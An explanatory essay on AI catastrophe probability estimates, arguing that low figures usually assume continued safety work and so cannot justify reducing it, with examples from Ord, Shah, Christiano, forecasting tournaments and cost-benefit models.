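# Low AI catastrophe estimates that assume continued safety effort, and their use as reasons to reduce it

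## What a risk estimate assumes about future safety effort

AI researchers and professional forecasters have published many estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, and some are low. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 1.5 percent, expecting governments and companies to continue most of their safety work. A reader who treats this estimate as a reason to cut that work overlooks the forecaster's assumption. The same forecaster would have given a different number for a world with the cut, perhaps a much higher one, and may never have published it.

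When a reader treats a low estimate as a reason to reduce safety effort, the size of the mistake depends on what the forecaster expected people to do about the risk and how much those actions would affect it. The reader can't learn either from the percentage alone.

### Catastrophe, mitigation and three kinds of estimate

Authors define catastrophe very differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They contrast this with forecasting tournaments in which the threshold was 800 million deaths. The tournament probabilities for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, while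 the expert panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over roughly the same period. Other authors count only human extinction or a takeover by AI systems. An estimate can therefore be low simply because its threshold is high, so a comparison of the risk with and without safety work has to use the same threshold for both.

Mitigation, or effort, means anything people do to lower the risk: AI safety research, safeguards built into products, regulation, monitoring, and preparing to respond when something goes wrong.

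An *all-things-considered estimate* is a forecaster's best guess of what will happen, averaged over the mitigation the forecaster expects. A *current-effort estimate* is the risk if mitigation stays at today's level. A *reduced-effort estimate* is the risk if someone withdraws a specified part of it. The part has to be specified because closing one government testing office would probably not add the same amount of risk as disbanding every company's safety team.

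*Self-undermining use* of an estimate means citing it to support an action that would make the estimate's assumption false. The reader who wants to cut safety work because of the 1.5 percent estimate is doing this.

### The estimate as an average

The word "averaged" in the definition of an all-things-considered estimate has an exact meaning, which comes from a basic rule of probability. List the levels of effort that might come about. Multiply the probability of each level by the risk at that level, and add up the results:

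P(catastrophe) = Σ P(effort level) × P(catastrophe at that effort level)

A forecaster might think there is a 90 percent chance that society will keep up its safety effort, in which case the risk is 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that society will cut it, in which case the risk is 6 percent. The forecaster would then publish an estimate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%.

The 1.5 percent estimate is an average over the two futures, and neither future has that risk. If society decides on the cut, the risk is 6 percent, four times the published figure. The forecaster still made no mistake, because 1.5 percent was correct when nobody knew whether the cut would come.

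The published figure also does little to constrain the risk under reduced effort. If the overall estimate is 1.5 percent and the risk with full effort is 1 percent, the implied risk after a cut depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a cut is. It is 2 percent if the probability of a cut is one in two, 6 percent if it is one in ten, as above, and 51 percent if it is one in a hundred (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 51% = 1.5%). The more confident a forecaster is that safety work will continue, the less readers can infer from the headline figure about the risk without it. The figure is equally compatible with safety work having no effect, in which case the risk is 1.5 percent with or without the cut. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the headline figure alone, so they cannot infer from it that a cut would be safe, even where it would be.

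So far the example has had two levels, with the higher one standing for today's effort. Many forecasters expect effort to grow as AI systems become more capable and more alarming. A third level takes care of that:

| Future effort | Probability | Risk at that level | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Stays at today's level | 0.3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| Falls | 0.1 | 6% | 0.6% |
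| All things considered | 1.0 | | 1.5% |

The headline estimate is again 1.5 percent, but the estimate for current effort is now 2 percent. Citing the 1.5 percent to argue for leaving safety budgets where they are is also self-undermining, because the forecaster assumed that safety effort would increase.

Both examples treat the 6 percent as the risk that the cut itself would bring. In a real forecast, a future with a cut may also differ in other ways from a future without one. For instance, people might cut safety effort because they have learned that the danger is small.

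### How far apart the levels can be

Published figures for different levels of effort sometimes differ by far more than these invented ones. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans for dealing with AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The risk of an AI takeover is 7 percent under the most demanding plan and 75 percent under the fifth, which involves almost no dedicated effort. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarized in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent if companies go at full speed through the takeoff period, when AI capabilities climb fastest. It falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are judgments that can't be checked against a record of past AI catastrophes,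 but they show that people who think about the question in detail can believe that risk depends very heavily on effort.

Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated the same risks twice, first assuming that nobody adds any AI-specific mitigation and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" mitigation. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the mean probability of catastrophe within five years fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. The drop is only a rough guide to what any policy would achieve, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short and acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. Still, the same experts gave two quite different numbers for the same risk, and a newspaper could quote either as what experts believe.

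Using an unconditional risk estimate where a conditional one is needed can change the result of an analysis. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI developers, requires a probability of catastrophe for a takeoff at full speed. Its baseline is the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. It also tries 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, whatever the speed. The paper treats 25 percent as a cautious lower case because a full-speed estimate should be higher than an unconditional one. Compared with racing, coordination between developers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points under the 75 percent estimate and by 21 under the 25 percent estimate. Part of that difference must come from different groups having made the two forecasts, but an analyst who treated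 the unconditional figure as a full-speed estimate would probably have understated the benefit of coordination.

### Self-defeating prophecies and the preparedness paradox

Two better-known ideas resemble self-undermining use. One is the self-defeating prophecy, a forecast that turns out false because people believe it and act on it. In July 2011 the authorities in Los Angeles closed ten miles of Interstate 405 for a weekend. Officials warned of gridlock throughout the region, and a county supervisor coined the word "Carmageddon". Taylor and Wachs (2014), in *Carmageddon in Los Angeles*, compared the traffic with that of ordinary summer weekends. Traffic on the 405 north and south of the closure fell by more than half, and it also fell on nearly all the likely detours. Most people had cancelled their trips. Drivers began to come back as they heard that the roads were clear.

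The Los Angeles warning changed the traffic by changing what drivers did. Use of a forecast can be self-undermining even if it has no such effect. Suppose a legislator cites the 1.5 percent in a speech for abolishing a safety agency, then loses the vote. The agency survives, the risk is unchanged, and the forecast may be accurate. The argument was still bad, because it applied a figure based mostly on futures with the agency to a future without it. If the legislator had won because colleagues believed the figure, the forecast would also have been self-defeating.

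The other idea, the preparedness paradox, concerns the past. When people see a danger coming and prevent most of the harm, others later notice how little harm there was and decide that the danger was never serious. After the Los Angeles weekend, one headline writer asked what the big deal had been. Acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer are larger cases. Governments restricted the pollutants responsible, and both problems eased. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"* describes a trend of online comments that cite such successes as proof that climate change is one more in a long line of hoaxes and exaggerations.

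In the preparedness paradox, people overlook mitigation that has already worked, whereas in self-undermining use they misread a forecast that assumes future mitigation. The two errors can reinforce each other, since a decade without a disaster makes it easier to believe that a low forecast does not depend on safety work.

A forecaster's risk estimate can fall because people acted to reduce the risk or because the risk was lower than previously thought. The lower estimate depends on continued action only in the first case. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives all-things-considered estimates of several existential risks, illustrates the difference with climate change. Humanity's response has reduced the risk by lowering emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they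 had feared, in which case the risk was lower all along.

### The trouble with "business as usual"

Forecasters can't prevent this confusion just by stating that a figure assumes "business as usual", because the phrase has no fixed meaning. The American Meteorological Society's glossary of meteorology defines it as governments, companies and individuals taking no action aimed specifically at limiting greenhouse emissions. Saeri and colleagues use it to mean that organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add nothing specific to AI. Companies and governments already do a good deal of AI safety work. The meteorologists' definition, applied to AI, would exclude all of that work and give a reduced-effort estimate of the most extreme kind, whereas Saeri and colleagues' definition includes it and gives a current-effort estimate.

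Climate researchers have also repeated a scenario's label without its explanation. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, traces the history of one of four pathways that scientists drew up around 2010 as inputs for climate models. Its designers chose RCP8.5 as a high-end case, with higher emissions than more than 90 percent of the other scenarios without climate policy in the literature. But it was the only one of the four with no climate policy, and the original paper described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Hundreds of later papers called it "business as usual" and left out "high-emission". Hausfather reports that Keywan Riahi, the original paper's lead author, regrets not having been clearer about the term. Leaving out the assumption made the default future look worse than the modelers thought it was, so this kind of error does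 not always favor people who want to do less.

Baselines also go out of date. Hausfather explains that by 2019, solar and wind power had become so cheap, and so many countries had adopted climate policies, that a huge expansion of coal no longer looked like what would happen if governments did nothing further. A current-effort estimate for AI needs a date for the same reason. The experts in the 2026 study answered in late 2025, so the "existing practices" in their baseline don't reflect changes that companies and governments have made since.

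## What published AI catastrophe estimates say about mitigation

Some forecasters have explained what safety effort they assumed. Toby Ord, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano each gave an estimate and some idea of how it would change if people did more or less. The questions in a large 2022 forecasting tournament didn't specify a level of effort, although some participants' written reasons show that they expected safety research and regulation to succeed. Most of the figures that made headlines in September 2026 came with no stated assumption about effort.

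### Ord's two bullets

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the following hundred years. His total for all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war, was 1 in 6. Unaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or humanity at large would reject. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so permanently losing control to AI could count even if people survive.

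Ord's 1 in 10 is an all-things-considered estimate that takes into account the growth in effort he expected. He wrote that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start to take the risks very seriously. If he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources staying at their level when he wrote, his figures would have been "substantially higher", but he thought they would then have overstated the real chance of disaster.

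Ord illustrated the difference with Russian roulette, in which one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 1 in 6 chance of dying. He suggested that humanity was perhaps heading for a game with two bullets but would remove one before it was time to pull the trigger, and might even have time to remove the other if people really tried. Two bullets give a 1 in 3 risk, so by this rough reckoning the total risk would have been twice as high if effort had stayed at its 2020 level.

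Ord gave no such figure for AI alone. Doubling his 1 in 10 would be a guess, because the response he expected might reduce the risk from AI by more or less than it reduces the risk from pandemics. Shah has cited another of Ord's figures, a 1 in 5 risk if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century. AGI is AI that can do more or less any work a person can. This figure is also double the 1 in 10, but the difference comes from the chance that nobody builds AGI this century, not from safety effort.

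Even Ord's higher estimate, which he compares to Russian roulette with two bullets, assumes that existing effort continues. He published no estimate for a world that does less than it did in 2020, and someone arguing for cuts to safety work would need one.

### Shah's estimate without longtermists

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed that there was about a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional action by longtermists. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and most people working to prevent human extinction at the time were longtermists of some kind. Shah set no end date. He considered only AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so the remaining 10 percent excludes misuse and indirect dangers, such as AI making nuclear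 war more likely.

The 10 percent is a reduced-effort estimate, but it excludes the future work of only one group. Shah's main reason for the estimate was that AI would probably develop gradually and fail in minor ways before it failed catastrophically. He expected AI researchers to respond by correcting the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He also expected the institutions that build AI to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He mentioned fairness as a precedent, because a great deal of research followed once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair.

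All of this is mitigation, whoever does it. A company that cited Shah's 90 percent as a reason to stop investigating its models' failures would be removing the condition he relied on most. Some of his other reasons would still apply, such as his doubt that future AI systems would resemble the single-minded maximizers in many of the classic arguments for AI risk.

In an online exchange after Ord's book came out, Shah gave the unconditional estimate that was missing from the interview. He wrote that it would be 1 in 20 if longtermists could halve the risk, and called this figure "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. With surprisingly large efforts by longtermists, he thought the risk might fall only to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because he expected each further addition to help less. Forecasters rarely estimate the risk at three levels of effort, though all three of these numbers are rough.

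Shah then revised the first two estimates upward because he had become more pessimistic about futures in which AI capabilities jump suddenly and leave little time for correction. His estimate without longtermist action rose by about 5 percentage points to roughly 15 percent, and his unconditional estimate rose by about 4 points to roughly 9 percent. The 90 percent figure predates this revision and applies to a scenario that Shah did not expect, one without longtermist action.

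### Christiano's correction

Christiano, who had led work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, gave similar estimates in an online discussion in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent with realistic efforts to avoid it, and at perhaps 50 percent with no policy effort. Even in the second case, he expected companies to do some safety work, because they wanted a good product or because their staff and leaders were at least modestly concerned.

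Later in the same thread he corrected himself. He put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at more like 50 percent if nobody makes any effort to avoid one. His unconditional estimate for the same kind of takeover was 15 percent. The 22 percent was higher because it also counted takeovers by more advanced systems that AI goes on to build. He thought an eventual takeover quite likely, "maybe more like 80-90%", if the complete lack of effort continued indefinitely.

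Christiano's corrected estimates imply that effort cuts the risk by more than two thirds, from 50 to 15 percent. The original pair implied a cut of a little more than half. Christiano warned that "no effort" is hard to define, so both reductions are rough.

Another participant asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day and nobody replaced them. He replied that his predictions were "not very related" to any alignment research then under way, and mostly reflected his uncertainty about how hard the problem would be. His 35-point gap therefore applies to a world where nobody ever tries to solve the problem. It is little help in estimating how much closing one research program in 2023 would have raised the risk, and on his view the increase might have been small.

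In the same discussion, two people attached different conditions to similar words. The participant who had started it put the risk above 95 percent if AI governance was "non-existent or mostly ineffective". When Christiano compared this with his own estimate of 50 percent, the participant explained that the condition was that whatever measures people tried proved insufficient. A world that spent heavily on safety and failed would also meet this condition, so the 95 percent figure is a poor guide to what happens if society spends less.

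### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Saeri and colleagues list probabilities of 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030 alongside their own results, and these match figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. In September 2025, the institute counted the 169 participants as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly political and economic ones a short time ahead. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but its table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

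Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams over four stages. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The organizers also gave prizes for good written explanations. It is still unknown how well reciprocal scoring identifies accurate long-range forecasts.

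The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. The extinction question, as Hadshar reports it, specified no level of safety effort, so participants had to rely on their own expectations of it. A survey after the tournament asked for estimates conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, not on a level of safety effort. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225 to 1 percent under that condition, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent.

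Each team's written explanation is the best evidence of what participants assumed about mitigation. One team wrote that several members thought safety research would keep advancing, and might produce breakthroughs, because AI safety and alignment were "such hot topics". Another reported that its optimists expected "that regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". A third wrote, "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI." Elsewhere, a forecaster imagined that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws to steer those researchers toward safer work.

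Some forecasters also assumed that humanity would defend itself. One team argued that a hostile AI would need to gain control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories, and that the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers would try to stop it. Military resistance would also count as mitigation, but a cut in AI safety budgets would leave most of it in place, because governments keep armies for other reasons. Such a cut would instead remove safety research and AI regulation. The optimists who expected regulation once AI became dangerous were relying on rules not yet written, so citing their low estimates as a reason not to write any would undermine those estimates.

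Other reasons for low estimates were unrelated to protection, and many concerned the pace of AI progress. Some teams thought AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs, and noted that AI enthusiasts' bold predictions had been wrong before. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that many of the others suspected the latest advances were the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

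Teams also stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated tribes survive without the rest of civilization. An AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others doubted that AI would bear humans ill will, or suggested that it would look for resources in space.

A forecaster who found it decisive that extinction would require killing even remote populations, such as those in the Sahara, could assume no AI safety work and still give almost the same extinction estimate. The argument is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. Superforecasters thought the death of a tenth of humanity was more than five times as likely as near-extinction, and a takeover that left people alive would not require reaching those remote populations.

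The teams didn't say how much weight they gave each reason, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.38 percent depends on mitigation. Expectations about mitigation seem to explain some of the disagreement between forecasters, so two people could agree on how dangerous AI would be without safeguards and still publish very different estimates. One team's pessimists did not believe that regulation was possible. Another team thought that safety research was falling behind, and mentioned an earlier tournament in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one somewhat related to safety.

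The participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion among catastrophic risks. The $50 billion question imagined a world where nobody was yet spending anything on such risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the survey after the tournament.

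Superforecasters' low AI estimates are among the easiest to cite against safety work, but the superforecasters favored AI over other risks for extra money. They did so even though they rated a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one from AI, at 4 percent versus 2.13 percent. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded on the margin, meaning that the next dollar would do more good there. The question offered no option of spending less on catastrophic risks overall, so the answers don't show whether participants wanted total spending to rise.

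### Faster progress and newer estimates

Participants last updated these forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

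Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, but nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Still, slow progress was one of the main arguments for the tournament's low estimates, and that argument is now much weaker. It mattered a lot to the superforecasters, whose estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. Someone who now expects AGI soon and still gives a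 low estimate needs other reasons. If one of those reasons is that people will respond well, the estimate depends more on mitigation than it did in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures from an expert panel surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The event was again the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

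These estimates are conditional on the speed of progress but don't specify how much mitigation takes place. The experts' explanations suggest that speed and mitigation are hard to separate. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt. The fivefold difference therefore reflects weaker protection as well as more capable AI. Some forecasters also expected "warning events" to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

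The panel's median expert also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report how much individual experts factored this expectation into their estimates of catastrophe. But a politician who cited the 2 percent estimate to oppose such restrictions would be citing experts most of whom expected them. The estimate also assumes slow progress, and people quoting it could omit that condition as easily as one about safety work.

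Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, asked their experts about two levels of effort. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put all 24 risks above 5 percent even with pragmatic mitigation.

Shah now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. In December 2025 Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Shah still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He had seen no compelling argument that it "happens by default", but he found the arguments for the risk strong enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

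"By default" can mislead in the same way as "business as usual". Part of Shah's optimism is about AI itself. He argued that companies train models on tasks that last a week at most, so models should learn to seize short-term rewards before they develop ambitious long-term goals. Another part depends on people doing safety work. As 80,000 Hours summarized his position to him, the ordinary alignment techniques that Google DeepMind and other companies already use will probably prevent a catastrophe. Shah expected safety research to keep up even when AI speeds up research in general, provided companies are willing to spend computing power on safety research.

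Shah said that DeepMind did not need a safety team but was spending money on one anyway. He also said that company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on what is done, at a technical level, to make AI systems safe.

### The extinction debate of September 2026

Much higher estimates became public in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger on the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The quote sets no condition on safety effort. Hubinger runs a safety team and presumably expects such teams to go on working, so the natural reading is an all-things-considered estimate, but he did not spell this out.

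At least one news outlet added a condition to Hubinger's estimate. The summary accompanying Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gave the chance as 10 percent "without proper safeguards". This turns his best guess about what will happen into an estimate of what would happen without adequate safeguards. If his guess already allowed for the safeguards he expected, he would presumably put the risk without them higher, and a reader of the summary would underestimate how much they matter.

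Journalists have reported several other estimates alongside Hubinger's without specifying a level of mitigation for any of them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which seems to cover more than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* adds that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, depending on the speaker. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

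Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, did state a condition. As Axios reported, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". He gave no percentage, but "I expect" normally means more likely than not. This is compatible with his lower estimate of 15 percent from 2023, because that figure also covers futures in which people solve the alignment problem or never build superintelligence.

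Only figures from one forecaster for one event show what that forecaster thought effort was worth. Sorted from the least assumed effort to the most, with unstated assumptions last, the main estimates are:

| Assumed effort | Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Did the forecaster state the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, indefinitely | Christiano, 2023 | Eventual AI takeover | 80–90% | Yes |
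| None | Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | 50% | Yes |
| No further action by longtermists; AI developers still fix problems | Shah, 2019, in AI Impacts | Extinction through misaligned AI | 10%, later about 15% | Yes; the developers' part appears among his reasons |
| Stays at the 2020 level | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years | About 1 in 3, from the two bullets | Yes |
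| Existing practices continue | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | 21.5% | Yes |
| Pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Same | 12% | Yes |
| What the forecaster expects | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 6 from any cause | Yes |
| What the forecaster expects | Shah, after 2019 | Extinction through misaligned AI | 5%, later about 9% | Yes |
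| What the forecaster expects | Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22%; 15% for AI that humans build | Yes |
| Surprisingly large effort by longtermists | Shah, after 2019 | Extinction through misaligned AI | 3–4%, before his upward revision | Yes |
| Unstated | Tournament participants, 2022, in Hadshar | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Only in some team explanations |
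| Unstated | Expert panel, 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) | Only in some explanations |
| Unstated | Hubinger, 2026, in Outlook India | Human extinction from AI within ten years | Over 10% | No |

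## Does a low estimate support reducing effort?

People who cite a low estimate against safety work seldom set out their whole argument. In steps, it would look something like this:

1. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe is low.
2. Low risks deserve little effort.
3. So society can reduce its effort to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Step 3 depends on the unstated premise that the risk will still be low after the reduction. An all-things-considered estimate doesn't establish that premise, because it averages over futures in which most of the effort probably continues. By the same reasoning, a patient whose medication keeps their blood pressure normal could conclude that it is safe to stop taking the pills.

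Commentators can leave out the premise of continued safety effort without citing any number. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct an argument that people would have several "checkpoints", or chances to step in, before a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at nearly everything) could destroy humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

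These answers are reassuring only if someone is watching for the danger and can act on it. That requires monitoring, working off switches, and agreement among competing developers, all of which are forms of mitigation. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would make good use of their chances to act. They point out that developers find it hard to predict what new models will be able to do, and that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023.

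Covid-19 tested a similar expectation, Ord's claim that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord reports that the unity lasted a few months before the response split along national and political lines. Spending on defenses against future pandemics was then disappointingly weak. But scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. So a forecaster who assumes a good response to AI is also forecasting how people will behave, and that forecast could be wrong in either direction.

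### Comparing the risk with and without a cut

Whether a cut makes sense depends on how much it would raise the risk. Let S be the money that the cut saves and L the loss if a catastrophe happens. The cut is worth making only if

S > L × (risk after the cut − risk if the effort continues)

with the savings and both risks covering the same period. Two forecasts with the same 1.5 percent headline can give opposite answers.

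Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies usually value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that rate, the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe equals the value of a million lives, which is also the number of deaths that Saeri and colleagues used as a threshold.

| | Effort matters | Effort makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
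| Risk if the effort continues | 1% | 1.5% |
| Risk after the cut | 6% | 1.5% |
| Headline estimate, with a 10% chance of a cut | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Rise in risk | 5 percentage points | None |
| Expected loss from the cut | $500 billion | $0 |

If effort matters as much as in the middle column, the cut has to save more than $500 billion. In the right-hand column it costs nothing in safety, and any saving at all would justify it. (As before, this treats the 6 percent as the risk that the cut itself would cause.)

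An estimate of the risk after effort is reduced sets an upper limit on the effort's value, because effort can't remove more risk than there would be without it. If a forecaster puts that risk at 1.5 percent, multiplying it by $10 trillion gives a limit of $150 billion. Someone who had only the headline estimate, which assumes continued effort, might wrongly apply the same limit. The $150 billion is less than a third of the effort's value in one case and far more than its value in the other.

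The level of risk without effort therefore still matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Moving some of it from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The extra research removes roughly half of the accumulated danger in both, but the reduction is 24 percentage points in the first and only 11 in the second. Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built from people's judgments about risk, so they illustrate the principle but are weak evidence of how well safety research works.

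### Do low risks deserve little effort?

Step 2 is reasonable when the possible loss is modest, but Jones shows that it can fail badly when the loss is human extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. During the pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, though Jones doesn't assume this was the ideal amount.

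A high value on life isn't enough to justify spending, because the spending also has to work. In Jones's model, spending a share x of GDP each year until the danger arrives leaves an extinction risk of

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger arrives in ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even if only the welfare of people alive today counts. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share falls to 5.9 percent.

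Jones also asked when the best amount to spend is zero. He approximates the answer by multiplying the value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk (0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate (one half). If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. The baseline gives 3. Cutting the risk, δ₀, to 0.1 percent gives 0.3, so spending isn't worthwhile at that level of effectiveness. Making the removable fraction of the risk five times smaller instead gives 0.6, also below 1.

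Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33 percent of the simulations, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. The model can therefore be used to support spending nothing by someone who believes that the risk is tiny or that almost nothing can be done about it, though it justifies enormous spending under other assumptions. The tournament's superforecasters also had low estimates, but they favored AI when dividing extra money among catastrophic risks.

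In this model, δ₀ is the risk without mitigation. Published forecasts rarely assume zero mitigation, so using one for δ₀ can make mitigation look less valuable than it is. In Jones's baseline, the best policy lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. A forecaster who expected society to follow that policy would publish 0.67 percent. If a reader then used 0.67 percent for δ₀ and left everything else unchanged, the best spending would appear to be about 11.5 percent of GDP. If society spent that amount, it would cut its mitigation budget by more than a quarter, and the true risk would rise to about 0.73 percent.

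### Lower danger or better protection

The best defense of the unstated premise is that the risk may be low because AI would do little harm even if nobody took precautions. In that case, the risk would stay low with less safety effort.

Ord's distinction between risks that people lowered and risks that they found to be lower helps here. His climate example can be made precise using climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gives a 95 percent chance that the figure is below 5°C. If governments abandoned climate policy, they would lose the benefit of lower emissions, but the climate would not become more sensitive.

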